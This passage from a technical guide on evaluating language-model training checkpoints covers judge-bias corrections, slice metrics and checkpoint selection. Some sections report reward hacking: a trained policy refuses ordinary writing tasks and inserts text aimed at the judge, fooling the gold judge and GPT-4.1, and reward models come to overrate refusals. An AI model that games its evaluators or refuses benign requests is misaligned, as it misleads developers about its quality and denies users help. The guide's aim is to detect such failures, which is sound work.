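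Landesberg did not train a policy, but the result matters for training because many reinforcement learning methods reward an answer for scoring above other answers to the same prompt. It also matters for choosing between checkpoints that answer the same prompts. Before relying on a judge for either purpose, developers should calculate how well its scores correlate with human scores within each prompt.

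### Correcting the win rate with human labels

If developers know how often a judge makes each kind of error, they can correct its win rate. To measure the errors, they need a calibration set, a random sample of comparisons labelled by both people and the judge. The correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of the checkpoint's true wins, as decided by people, that the judge also counts as wins. Specificity is the share of the checkpoint's true losses that the judge also counts as losses.

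The formula is the one used earlier to correct a refusal classifier, whose false-positive rate is one minus its specificity:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{judge rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

The formula assumes that every comparison has a winner, so developers have to leave out ties or use a version with three categories.

The table applies the formula to two checkpoints:

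| | Early checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's win rate | 62% | 66% |
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Specificity | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Corrected win rate | 64% | 60% |
| Corrected win rate using the early checkpoint's labels | 64% | 72% |

For the early checkpoint, the corrected rate is $(0.62 + 0.70 - 1)/(0.80 + 0.70 - 1) = 0.32/0.50$, or 64%. For the later one, it is $0.21/0.35$, or 60%. The win rate measured by the judge rose by 4 points while the corrected rate fell by 4, because the judge counts 45% of the later checkpoint's losses as wins, compared with 30% for the early one. The policy may have learned a style that makes its worse answers harder for the judge to recognise.

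If the developer reuses the old labels, as in the last row, the corrected rate for the later checkpoint becomes 72%, which is further from the true rate than the uncorrected 66%. People therefore need to label new comparisons as the policy changes.

Lee and colleagues assume that a judge's error rates stay the same as long as its instructions don't change. Under that assumption, their correction remains valid even if the checkpoint starts winning more often. However, they recognise that length and style can affect a judge's verdicts, and optimisation tends to change both.

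The correction also adds uncertainty. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0 + q_1 - 1)^2},$$

where $p$ is the judge's win rate on $n$ comparisons, $\theta$ the corrected rate, $q_1$ the sensitivity and $q_0$ the specificity. The calibration set contains $m_1$ true wins and $m_0$ true losses. With 2,000 judged comparisons and 100 labels of each kind, the early checkpoint's win rate is 64% with a margin of about 13 points either way. The developer could not tell it apart from the later checkpoint's 60%.

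If the developer ignored the judge and calculated a win rate from 200 human votes, the margin would be only about 7 points. Under the formulas, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to exceed about 0.85 before its corrected win rate can be more precise than one calculated from the same number of human votes. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena comparisons, and none was accurate enough, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, which they found easier, even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

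The correction would still save money if one calibration set were used for twenty checkpoints. But reusing the set is only safe while the judge's error rates stay the same, and a developer cannot know that without new labels.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, gets more precision from the same labels. The developer draws a random sample of a checkpoint's comparisons, has people label them, and calculates

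$$\hat\theta = \bar h + \lambda\,(\bar j_{\text{all}} - \bar j_{\text{sample}}),$$

where $\bar h$ is the human win rate on the sample and $\bar j$ is the judge's win rate, on all comparisons or on the sample. The weight $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the judge's verdicts predict the human ones well.

Suppose people prefer the checkpoint in 63% of 200 sampled comparisons. The judge prefers it in 60% of the same 200 and in 62% of all 2,000. The sample therefore seems to contain slightly too many comparisons that went against the checkpoint. With a weight of 0.5, the estimate becomes $63 + 0.5 \times 2 = 64\%$. The judge's average bias cancels out because it appears in both judge rates.

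If $\rho$ is the correlation between human and judge verdicts, $m$ human labels out of $n$ comparisons are worth about

$$\frac{m}{1 - \rho^2(1 - m/n)}$$

labels without a judge. For the early checkpoint above, $\rho^2$ is about 0.24, so 200 labels are worth 256, and the margin of error shrinks from 6.7 to 5.9 points. This is a modest gain, but the correction based on sensitivity and specificity had a margin of 13.

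*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that $\rho^2$ should be at least 0.4 and a judge below 0.2 is not worth using. It also recommends at least 30 human labels for each model or condition. Developers who adjust the judge's prompt should do so on separate data, because tuning it on the calibration labels would hide its errors.

Prediction-powered inference is less suitable for old labels than the formula that uses sensitivity and specificity. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. If people preferred the checkpoint in 75% of the old comparisons, this judge would also report 75%, so the estimated correction would be zero. For a later checkpoint with a true win rate of 50%, the judge would report 60%, and prediction-powered inference with full weight would not remove the 10-point error.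 The formula would give 50%. If the judge's error rates have changed, both methods fail with old labels. Fresh random labels from the checkpoint being evaluated avoid the problem, and prediction-powered inference is then usually the better choice.

### Two corrections that changed a conclusion

Arawjo built these methods into evalstats, a free software package, and demonstrated it on two examples. The first used simulated data, so the right answer was known. In it, a developer wanted to know whether new style instructions improved a system's written feedback. An LLM judge scored 60 pieces of feedback written with the instructions and 60 written without them, on a scale up to 25. Feedback written with the instructions scored 0.08 points lower on average, with a 95% interval from −1.15 to 0.98, so the instructions seemed to make no difference.

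The simulated judge favoured long answers, and the instructions made answers shorter. After evalstats corrected the scores using 15 human labels for each version, the new version was ahead by 1.43 points (interval 0.53 to 2.32), close to the true improvement of 1.5. A length correction might also have helped, but the developer would first have had to suspect length, whereas human labels correct the average error whatever its cause. The correction reversed the verdict in only about 63% of repeated simulations.

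The second example used real essays by students learning English. Six judges from different providers scored 860 essays on four topics. On a sample of 30 essays per topic, the average of their scores agreed with trained human raters at a weighted kappa of 0.66, which researchers often call "substantial" agreement. The judges' scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.00019), but there was no good evidence of a difference after correction (p = 0.31) or in the human scores for all the essays (p = 0.47). The judges had mainly overrated essays on one topic, by 0.15 points on a five-point scale.

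High agreement between an automated judge and human raters can make false positives more likely. In Arawjo's simulations with five-point ratings, the risk was greatest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90 on several common measures. This may be because a judge with little random error gives very precise averages, so even a small bias becomes statistically significant. For yes-or-no verdicts, a higher kappa reduced the risk, but in one simulation a judge with a kappa of 0.81 still produced false positives about 37% of the time.

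These examples are about average scores, and Arawjo leaves corrections for win rates to future work. The basic formula still applies because a win rate is also an average, with wins counted as 1, ties as 0.5 and losses as 0. However, the package's tests may need further checks before developers use them on comparisons with many ties.

### How judges and users rate refusals

Automated judges and people differ in a known direction when they rate refusals. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) compared the votes of Chatbot Arena users with the verdicts of GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B on about 50,000 pairs of answers. A classifier separated ethical refusals, which cite harm or other moral concerns, from technical refusals, which cite a limitation such as a lack of current data.

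Users chose an ethical refusal over the other answer only 8% of the time, compared with 31% for GPT-4o and 27% for Llama. But users also declared many more ties than the judges did, which exaggerates the difference. Counting each tie as half a win gives the following win rates, in per cent:

| Type of answer | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 51.5 | 50.5 | 51.5 |
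| Ethical refusal | 28.5 | 40.5 | 34.5 |
| Technical refusal | 35.5 | 34.0 | 28.5 |

The judges still rated ethical refusals 6 to 12 points higher than users did. GPT-4o rated technical refusals about the same as users did, and Llama rated them lower, so the judges were not lenient towards all refusals. Pasch suggests that safety training leads the judges to treat ethical refusals as responsible behaviour. Both models are old, and a current judge might be more or less lenient.

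Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, points out that raw votes do not isolate the effect of refusing, since models refuse some kinds of prompt far more than others. This is less of a problem for the comparison between users and judges, because they rated the same answers. To estimate the effect of refusals, Kireyev used conversation logs in which a model refused a request from one user and answered a nearly identical request from another. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and user group with enough data, a refusal clearly reduced the share of users who sent another message, by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

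Users are sometimes wrong about refusals, since someone who asks for help with a crime will vote against a correct one. Pasch takes no position on whether users or judges have the better standard, but on benign prompts a judge's leniency towards refusals is clearly an error. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a user study of safety guardrails, found that users reacted most negatively to direct refusals and least negatively to partial help. Developers should therefore include enough refusals in the calibration set to measure the judge's errors on them separately.

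### High scores from a policy that refuses

A policy can exploit a judge's errors on refusals without being trained against that judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. They trained smaller judges to imitate its scores, trained policies against the smaller judges, and used the gold judge to score the resulting policies.

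When the smaller judges gave a score without reasoning first, the training reward rose while the gold score fell, a familiar pattern. When they wrote out their reasoning first, both rose. The gold score rose slowly for about the first 700 to 1,000 training steps, then much faster.

Liu and colleagues inspected 100 outputs from a policy with 8 billion parameters and found that every one refused an ordinary writing task and included text aimed at the judge. They changed the gold judge's instructions several times to counter the behaviour, but the judge still failed to detect it.

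The policy also scored well with a judge that wasn't used in its training. On the creative writing prompts of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred its answers to the baseline's 89.6% of the time, a higher score than Gemini 2.5's. The policy scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. But another 8-billion-parameter policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts by similar means. Those scores included a correction for style. Policies built on two other starting models did not score as well on the benchmark.

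The smaller judges' agreement with the gold judge did little to predict whether policies trained against them would score well with the gold judge. Two judges with 4 billion parameters had almost the same chance-corrected agreement with it, 0.86 and 0.85. Policies trained against the first got high scores from the gold judge, while those trained against the second got high scores only from their own training judge. The main difference between the two judges was that the first was trained on the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores.

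New human labels would have exposed the problem. If people preferred the baseline in every creative writing comparison, GPT-4.1's specificity would be 10.4% and the corrected win rate would be zero. With the sensitivity of 0.80 and specificity of 0.70 from the early checkpoint, the same correction would give a win rate of 119%, which is impossible and a sign that the labels are out of date.

Tracking the refusal rate on benign prompts would have revealed the problem with even less effort. If the 100 inspected outputs were typical, the policy was refusing nearly every ordinary request, and a simple keyword search would probably have found most of these refusals. A model classifier would be riskier, because text aimed at a judge might also mislead the classifier. Whichever method they use, developers should read a few dozen answers themselves whenever a judge's win rate rises suddenly.

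## Metrics for slices of the prompts

Developers can calculate any of these measurements separately for each slice, meaning a group of evaluation prompts that share an attribute such as language. Slices are needed because an overall average can rise while the answers to one kind of prompt get much worse.

Suppose that 4% of the prompts are in Swahili, and a developer measures two checkpoints' win rates against the same baseline:

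| Prompts | Share | Early checkpoint | Later checkpoint | Effect on the overall win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 4% | 52% | 38% | −0.6 points |
| All others | 96% | 55.1% | 57.8% | +2.6 points |
| All | 100% | 55% | 57% | +2 points |

The win rate on Swahili prompts fell by 14 points, but this lowered the overall win rate by only 0.6 points, and a modest gain on other prompts more than offset it. Drops in smaller slices are even easier to miss. According to *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025), only 0.6% of Chatbot Arena prompts ask for SQL, so a 20-point fall on those prompts would lower the overall win rate by 0.12 points.

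Real model upgrades also mix gains and losses. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) put 900 benchmark questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably worse if its success rate fell by at least 20 points and the fall was statistically significant. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score on IFBench rose by 1.9 points, but 8.3% of its prompts became reliably worse. From GPT-5.5 to Sol, the average score on a set of olympiad mathematics problems fell by 4.1 points, but 9% of the problems became reliably better. When Xu and Wu shuffled the version labels 1,000 times, almost no questions met their criteria, so noise does not explain these changes. The study covers finished products and single questions, but gains and losses can also cancel out between checkpoints.

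*CapTrack* (2026), which measures forgetting after post-training, also found that results for groups of capabilities differed significantly from the flat average over all benchmarks.

### Building the slices

Six attributes cover most of what a developer needs:

| Attribute | Example slices | How to assign prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Coding, translation, advice | Label from a language model |
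| Topic sensitivity | Medicine, self-harm, politics | Label from a language model, with a sample checked by people |
| Language | Swahili, Catalan | Language-detection program |
| Difficulty | Easy, medium, hard | Human rating or the starting model's success rate |
| Expected answer length | A sentence, a paragraph, an essay | Label from a language model, or the length of the starting model's answer |
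| Conversation length | First message, later messages | Count of the user's messages |

Hand-written rules take little compute and are consistent, but they work only for attributes that a program can detect. A language model can label subtler attributes, such as whether a chemistry question involves a sensitive topic. Its labelling mistakes make real changes look smaller. If the win rate falls by 14 points on medical prompts and rises by 2.7 on other prompts, but a quarter of the prompts labelled "medical" concern something else, the measured fall is only about 10 points. The developer should label each prompt once and reuse the label for every checkpoint, because relabelling could itself change the results.

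Clustering doesn't require a list of categories. A program converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups prompts whose embeddings are close together. This can reveal a kind of prompt that nobody thought to list. But a cluster may reflect only similar wording, so someone has to read a sample of its prompts before naming it.

Slices often overlap. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) notes that prompts in a public set of 140,000 Arena comparisons often belong to several categories. A Swahili coding question would count in two slices, so one problem can appear as two failures. The overlap also means that the developer cannot calculate the overall win rate by adding up the slices. The benign and harmful prompt sets used for refusal rates are also slices, and they can be subdivided in the same way.

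### Why the answer must not define the slice

If results are grouped by a feature of the answer that training changes, such as length, the groups will contain different prompts for different checkpoints. For example, two checkpoints may write long answers to different prompts, so comparing their results on long answers doesn't compare them on the same prompts.

Imagine a test set with equal numbers of easy, medium and hard prompts, on which a policy wins 70%, 55% and 40% of comparisons. Training leaves all three win rates unchanged. The only difference is that the early checkpoint wrote long answers just to the hard prompts, while the later one also writes them to the medium ones:

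| Group | Early checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 40% (hard) | 47.5% (medium and hard) |
| Short answers | 62.5% (easy and medium) | 70% (easy) |
| All answers | 55% | 55% |

Both groups appear to improve by 7.5 points, although the policy has not improved on any kind of prompt. The averages rose because the medium prompts moved from the short-answer group, where they lowered the average, to the long-answer group, where they raise it.

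Medical statisticians call this error conditioning on a post-treatment variable. *Defining and Estimating Intervention Effects* gives an example in which aggressive treatment has no effect on anyone's risk of a heart attack. Among patients who developed kidney failure, 30% of those treated aggressively had a heart attack, compared with 24% of those untreated. The treatment had prevented kidney failure in some patients, so the treated patients who still developed it were not comparable with the untreated patients who did. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) cites the rule of thumb that analysts should not condition on such variables when estimating an average effect. The length-matched pairs described earlier carry the same risk.

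Training cannot change the prompts or the starting model's answers, so slices based on either stay the same. However, using the same answers both to define difficulty and to measure the starting model makes later checkpoints look better than they are. Suppose the starting model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, and the developer labels the ones it happened to fail as "hard". Its score on the hard questions is then 0%, while a later checkpoint of equal ability will score about 50% and seem to have improved. Measuring the starting model on a second set of its answers avoids this.

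Writing the slices down before training has another advantage. It stops a developer from redrawing the boundaries until an unwelcome result disappears.

### Estimating the win rate on a small slice

A random sample of 400 prompts contains about 16 in Swahili. The standard error of a win rate from 16 comparisons is about 12 points, so the difference between the two checkpoints' win rates has a standard error of about 17 points. A 14-point fall would be indistinguishable from chance. With 200 Swahili prompts, the standard error of each win rate is about 3.5 points and that of the difference about 5, so the same fall would be unlikely to be due to chance.

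The developer can therefore oversample the slice, adding 184 Swahili prompts to the 16 already drawn. The overall win rate then has to give each slice its normal share:

$$\text{overall win rate} = 0.04 \times \text{Swahili} + 0.96 \times \text{others}.$$

For the later checkpoint, this gives $0.04 \times 38 + 0.96 \times 57.8 = 57\%$. If the developer averaged all 584 comparisons without weighting them, the win rate would appear to fall from 54% to 51% instead of rising from 55% to 57%. The shares should come from a random sample of real use.

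Oversampling twenty slices to 200 prompts each requires 4,000 comparisons per checkpoint, and few developers can afford human raters for that many. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) observes that analysts tend to drop very small groups or merge them into a category such as "other". Merging Swahili and Catalan into "other languages" could hide a fall in win rate on Swahili prompts if the win rate on Catalan prompts rose.

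Shrinkage is an alternative that moves each slice's estimate towards the overall average, and moves small slices furthest. Let $y_g$ be the measured win rate on slice $g$, $n_g$ its number of comparisons and $\bar y$ the overall win rate. The estimate is

$$\hat\mu_g = w_g\,y_g + (1-w_g)\,\bar y, \qquad w_g = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n_g},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a single comparison (about 0.5) and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true win rates across slices. If $\tau$ is 5 points, a measured win rate of 38% from 16 comparisons has a weight of 0.14 and becomes 54%. The same 38% from 200 comparisons has a weight of 0.67 and becomes 44%.

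*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) develops a more flexible version for slices that combine several attributes. The method estimates from the data how much of the variation comes from each attribute and how much from the combination. An estimate for Swahili coding prompts could then draw on all Swahili prompts and all coding prompts. In the paper's tests, the method always matched strong earlier methods and sometimes clearly beat them. It improved further with summary data from other organisations that had tested the same model. Borrowing data from earlier checkpoints in the same way would pull the new estimates towards the old results and could hide the change that the developer is looking for.

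Medical researchers face a similar problem when they ask whether a drug works in particular groups of patients. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) cites evidence, from identical late-stage trials, that shrinkage can predict results better than separate estimates do.

Shrinkage makes estimates more accurate on average, but it is least accurate for a slice that really is exceptional. In the example, it raises an alarming win rate of 38% to 54%, which looks harmless. Shrunk estimates are useful for ranking slices and deciding where to collect more data. For a slice where failure would be serious, the developer should also check the raw win rate and its margin of error, and collect more comparisons if the margin is too wide to rule out a large fall.

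### Testing many slices at once

If nothing has changed and a developer tests one slice at the 5% level, there is a 5% chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent slices, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%.

The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each of 20 slices would then need a p-value below 0.0025, which means that many real declines would go unnoticed. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, published in 1995, is less strict because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged slices instead of the chance of any false alarm at all. The developer

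1. calculates a p-value for the change in each of the $L$ slices and sorts them from smallest to largest,
2. compares the p-value at rank $r$ with the threshold $qr/L$, where $q$ is the acceptable share of false alarms,
3. finds the highest rank at which the p-value is at or below its threshold, and
4. flags the slices at that rank and every rank before it.

With 20 slices and $q = 0.10$, the results might look like this:

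| Rank | p-value | Threshold | At or below threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 | No |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.025 | No |
| 6 | 0.048 | 0.030 | No |
| 7 to 20 | Above 0.10 | 0.035 to 0.100 | No |

The developer flags the first four slices, including the third, because the fourth meets its threshold. Six slices would count as significant without a correction, and only one would with Bonferroni. The guarantee assumes that the tests are independent or related in certain ways, and tests on overlapping slices may not meet that assumption.

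Missing a real decline can be worse than investigating a false alarm. For a few slices chosen in advance, such as questions about self-harm, a developer may therefore prefer to investigate every suspicious decline, even if some of that effort is wasted.

### Searching for slices automatically

A fixed list of prompt slices cannot reveal a failure that nobody anticipated. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) explains that early programs for finding failing groups used the data's existing labels, while later ones grouped examples by their embeddings. *CASPER* (2026) describes SliceTeller, a hybrid that looks for frequent patterns in labels and model predictions.

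*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) organises a test set into a tree. A language model describes the skill that each prompt requires, and a program clusters these descriptions, then repeatedly splits the clusters until each contains a single prompt. The language model names every branch. The program searches from the top and reports branches on which the evaluated model scores significantly below a chosen threshold, moving to a finer level where only part of a branch is weak. On MATH, GPT-4o mini solved 75.1% of problems about combinations and arrangements but only 49.1% of those that used trigonometry to analyse geometric figures.

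These findings generalised reasonably well to new prompts. When Zeng and colleagues sorted new prompts into the same branches, performance on the weak branches generally stayed below the threshold. Training data written to address the weaknesses also raised accuracy on MATH 2.5 times as much as data written for mathematics in general. The same method works with win rates, so a developer could use it to find the prompts on which a checkpoint most often loses to its baseline.

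Tjuatja and Neubig compare two models word by word. For each word in a large collection of text, they combine an embedding of the word in its context with the probability that each model gives it. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks such data into a few recurring features at a time, then finds groups of words that one model predicts better. They applied this method to Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters before and after chat training. Chat training raised average perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, from 9.9 to 13.9, but it improved prediction on some features of dialogue. The method measures how well models predict existing text, which is different from how well they answer, and the researchers judged their results mainly by inspection.

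### Whether a search finds more than noise

A program that examines thousands of groups will always find some with high error rates, and critics of slice search object that many of these arise by chance. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) provide good evidence for this in *Measurement Under Selection*. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 115 questions from LongBench v2, a benchmark about long documents, and it answered 56 correctly. SliceLine, an established search program, found groups with error rates of 85% to 93%.

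The researchers then checked 34 properties of the questions, such as the number of names they contained. In the data used for the search, error rates differed by at least 10 points for 20 of the properties. Only one passed an ordinary significance test, and none passed after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. On questions held back from the search, that one property's difference shrank from 36 points to 5. Luck probably exaggerated the original difference, as it exaggerates the score of a checkpoint picked as the best of many.

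Real patterns can pass the same check. In another test, the model had to find codes in linked tables, and Repantis and colleagues deliberately made some questions harder by requiring three lookups instead of one. The error rate was 65% on the harder questions and 7.5% on the rest, and the gap was large in both halves of the data. Five of the six patterns they confirmed involved the three-lookup questions, so those five probably reflect the same weakness.

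The usual reply to the objection is to treat each flagged slice as a hypothesis, collect new prompts for those slices only, and repeat the comparison. With about 200 new prompts, answered by both checkpoints, this test would detect a true 14-point fall roughly 80% of the time. Re-splitting the old results does not count as confirmation, because the developer already used them to help select the slice.

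The procedure in *Measurement Under Selection* often misses real differences in small samples. With only 55 to 80 questions in each half of the data, it confirmed a true difference of 15 points in fewer than 10% of simulations. It reached 80% only when the difference was between about 36 and 47 points. A search that confirms nothing in a small sample is therefore very weak evidence that no slice has failed. Repantis and colleagues also found that their own method of screening patterns reported false patterns more often than Benjamini–Hochberg, so a developer has little reason to replace the standard procedure.

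Even a confirmed decline may come from the voters or the scoring program rather than the policy. Zeng and colleagues applied their tree to Chatbot Arena and found a branch about sensitive communication on which two weak models, Zephyr-7B and Alpaca 13B, ranked well above GPT-4. Many of its prompts were toxic requests, and voters had preferred models that complied over models that refused. In Xu and Wu's study, Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 on IFBench under strict rules but only 0.04 points lower when the scoring program ignored superficial formatting.

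### Judge errors within a slice

LLM judges make slice results harder to interpret because their accuracy varies between slices. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a test of riddles from many language communities, agreement ranged from a kappa of 0.65 for Swahili to 0.98 for Belarusian and Catalan. Accuracy also varied with difficulty in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, where judges given the basic prompt were right about 98% of the time when annotators had nearly agreed, but 62% of the time on ambiguous items. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges agreed with one another fairly well on explicit signals, such as whether an answer about violence was a refusal, but poorly on cultural sensitivity.

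Like raters' random mistakes, a judge's errors make real changes look smaller even if they favour neither side. The change in the judge's win rate equals the change in the true win rate multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). If both are 0.60 on Swahili prompts, the factor is 0.2, and the fall from 52% to 38% appears as a fall from 50.4% to 47.6%. If both are 0.85 on English prompts, the factor is 0.7. The win rate will therefore tend to look most stable on the slice where the judge is least accurate.

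Developers can apply the correction formula for a single judge to each slice, using error rates measured on that slice. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a similar extension for judges with uneven accuracy. But measuring error rates with 100 human labels per slice takes 2,000 labels for 20 slices, and the judge may have biases that don't follow the slice boundaries.

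CaLLM, introduced in *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026), corrects many groups together. It starts from the judge's confidence that people will prefer the first answer, which can be well calibrated overall but biased within groups. Suppose the judge gives 70% confidence to a set of comparisons. In half of them, the first answer is longer and people choose it 60% of the time. In the other half, it is shorter and people choose it 80% of the time. People choose the first answer 70% of the time on average, which matches the judge's confidence, but the judge overrates the longer answers by 10 percentage points and underrates the shorter ones by 10.

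Multicalibration requires the confidence to be right within every group. For a group $g$, CaLLM's bias measure is

$$\mathrm{bias}_g = \max_I \Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,Y - f(X) \mid X \in g,\ f(X) \in I\,\big]\Big|,$$

where $X$ is a comparison, $Y$ is 1 if people prefer the first answer and 0 otherwise, $f(X)$ is the judge's confidence and $I$ is a band of confidence, such as 60% to 80%. In the example, the bias is 10 points for both groups. A typical multicalibration algorithm looks for a group and band in which the confidence is wrong on average, adjusts it, and repeats until only small errors remain.

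CaLLM uses an algorithm from *MCGrad* (2025) that can find the groups itself. The algorithm takes the judge's original confidence and a compressed version of the difference between the two answers' embeddings, and learns the adjustments from comparisons labelled by people. The researchers tested it on five datasets of 709 to 73,900 comparisons, using Meta's Muse Glimmer as the judge. They measured errors related to the answers' position, their length and whether they came from the judge's own model family.

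The median reduction in calibration error was 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for model family. The best results from the other methods, which included a length correction like AlpacaEval's, were 36%, 22% and 31%. Accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, and from 63% to 69% on the largest dataset. This gain makes sense because the method changes a verdict only when the corrected confidence crosses 50%. If that confidence is right on average, the new verdicts will be right more often than the old ones.

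Telling the algorithm which groups to correct reduced the remaining length-related error by about 32% on average. Specifying the groups is probably important for slices of prompts, because subtracting one answer's embedding from the other's suppresses whatever the two have in common, which would normally include their language and topic. A developer worried about Swahili prompts should therefore supply the language as a labelled group instead of relying on the algorithm to discover it.

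Small slices still need human labels with CaLLM. Its guarantees are weaker for rare groups, and the three cases where another method did better were all on the two smallest datasets. After correction, position-related error was 2.8% on the largest dataset but 13.4% on the smallest. A slice with 4% of the prompts would have contributed only about 28 comparisons to the smallest dataset, far too few to learn a reliable adjustment. For such a slice, the developer would do better to use the human labels to compare the two checkpoints directly.

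## Reading the measurements together and choosing a checkpoint

A rise in the judge's win rate may mean that the answers have improved, that they have become longer or that the policy is exploiting an error in the judge. The human win rate and the answer lengths at the same checkpoints usually show which explanation is most likely. The table lists possible combinations of measurements during a run, with a likely cause and the next check for each.

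| What changes | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Judge win rate rises, human win rate is flat, length rises | The judge overrates long answers | Length-controlled win rate, then new human labels |
| Benign refusals rise with the harmlessness reward | The reward model overrates refusals | Score a refusal and a helpful answer to the same benign prompts |
| Proxy reward rises, gold score falls | The policy exploits errors in the training scorer | Have people grade early and late answers |
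| Both win rates rise, experts find more factual errors | Answers are more persuasive but less accurate | Raters' error rate on pairs where only the baseline is right |
| Human win rate rises, mathematics falls | Skill loss, truncation or a format the grader rejects | Read the newly failed answers |
| Judge win rate and benign refusals both jump | The policy fools the judge | Read a few dozen answers |
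| Benign and harmful refusals both fall | A general shift towards compliance | Share of dangerous answers to disguised requests |
| Overall win rate rises, one slice falls | Damage to one kind of prompt, or chance | New prompts for that slice |
| Human win rate falls, nothing else changes | Raters' standards have shifted, or no test covers the fault | Repeat an old comparison with the same raters |

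These causes are only starting points. The first pattern would also appear if a strong judge detected a gain in accuracy that hurried raters missed. The judge's win rate would then stay high after a length correction, and experts who checked the facts would agree with the judge.

### A worked run

In the invented run below, a developer trains a policy for 800 steps and tests five checkpoints. Both win rates are against the starting model. The human win rates come from 600 comparisons per checkpoint, and the refusal and mathematics figures come from 1,000 prompts each.

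| Step | Proxy reward | Median length (tokens) | Benign refusals | Judge win rate | Human win rate | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 240 | 4% | 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 200 | 0.8 | 265 | 4% | 58% | 57% | 62% |
| 400 | 1.3 | 310 | 5% | 63% | 59% | 61% |
| 600 | 1.7 | 420 | 9% | 67% | 54% | 58% |
| 800 | 2.0 | 560 | 16% | 71% | 48% | 55% |

Step 800 has the highest proxy reward and the highest judge win rate, so anyone using either measure alone would choose it. But its human win rate is 11 points below that of step 400, about twice the 5.6-point margin of error on the difference.

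The Bradley–Terry formula converts the proxy rewards of the four trained checkpoints into predicted win rates of 69%, 79%, 85% and 88%. At step 200, the human win rate is already 12 points below the prediction, but raters still prefer the new answers to the old ones, so the gap is no reason to stop training.

The gap between the judge and the raters grows from 1 point at step 200 to 4, 13 and then 23 points. It widens most after step 400, when the answers also start to lengthen quickly, so the judge probably overrates long answers. Refusals tend to be short, so a preference for length does not explain why refusals of benign requests quadruple. The reward model probably overrates refusals as well. Refusals and truncated answers may also account for some of the drop in the mathematics score.

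### Choosing between steps 200 and 400

The human win rates at steps 200 and 400 are too close to tell apart. The standard error of their difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.57 \times 0.43}{600} + \frac{0.59 \times 0.41}{600}} = 0.028,$$

so step 400 leads by 2 points with a margin of 5.6. It could be almost 8 points better or almost 4 points worse. Using the same prompts for both checkpoints would narrow this range somewhat, but probably not enough to settle the question.

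The developer could reasonably choose step 400. Its 2-point lead is still the best available estimate, and if the developer had no earlier reason to favour either checkpoint, it would imply about a 76% chance that step 400 is better. The one-point rise in refusals and the one-point drop in mathematics could both be noise.

But those small changes go in the same direction as the large ones that follow. Refusals of 4%, 4%, 5%, 9% and 16% look like a trend that has begun by step 400. Answers at step 400 are also 17% longer than those at step 200, which alone might account for a 2-point lead. Unmeasured faults have also had another 200 steps to develop.

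Step 200 is therefore probably the better choice. Statisticians use a similar rule when they choose the simplest model whose score is within one standard error of the best. Here the best win rate is 59% with a standard error of 2 points, and step 200 only just qualifies. A developer whose users mostly want casual conversation could still defend step 400.

Win rates of 57% and 59% against the same baseline imply that the second checkpoint would beat the first only about 52% of the time in a direct comparison. Reliably detecting so small an advantage would take about 4,900 judgements. The money for these judgements would be better spent on having experts check the facts in a sample of answers from both checkpoints.

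The refusal and mathematics results rule out step 600. Its human win rate is 5 points lower than step 400's, but that difference is also within the margin of error, so the win rate alone does not rule it out.

### Avoiding a lucky score

The checkpoint with the highest measured score usually owes part of that score to chance. If four checkpoints are equally good and each win rate has an independent standard error of 2 points, the highest measured win rate will exceed the true value by about 2 points on average, which is as large as step 400's lead. With 20 checkpoints, the average excess is 3.7 points.

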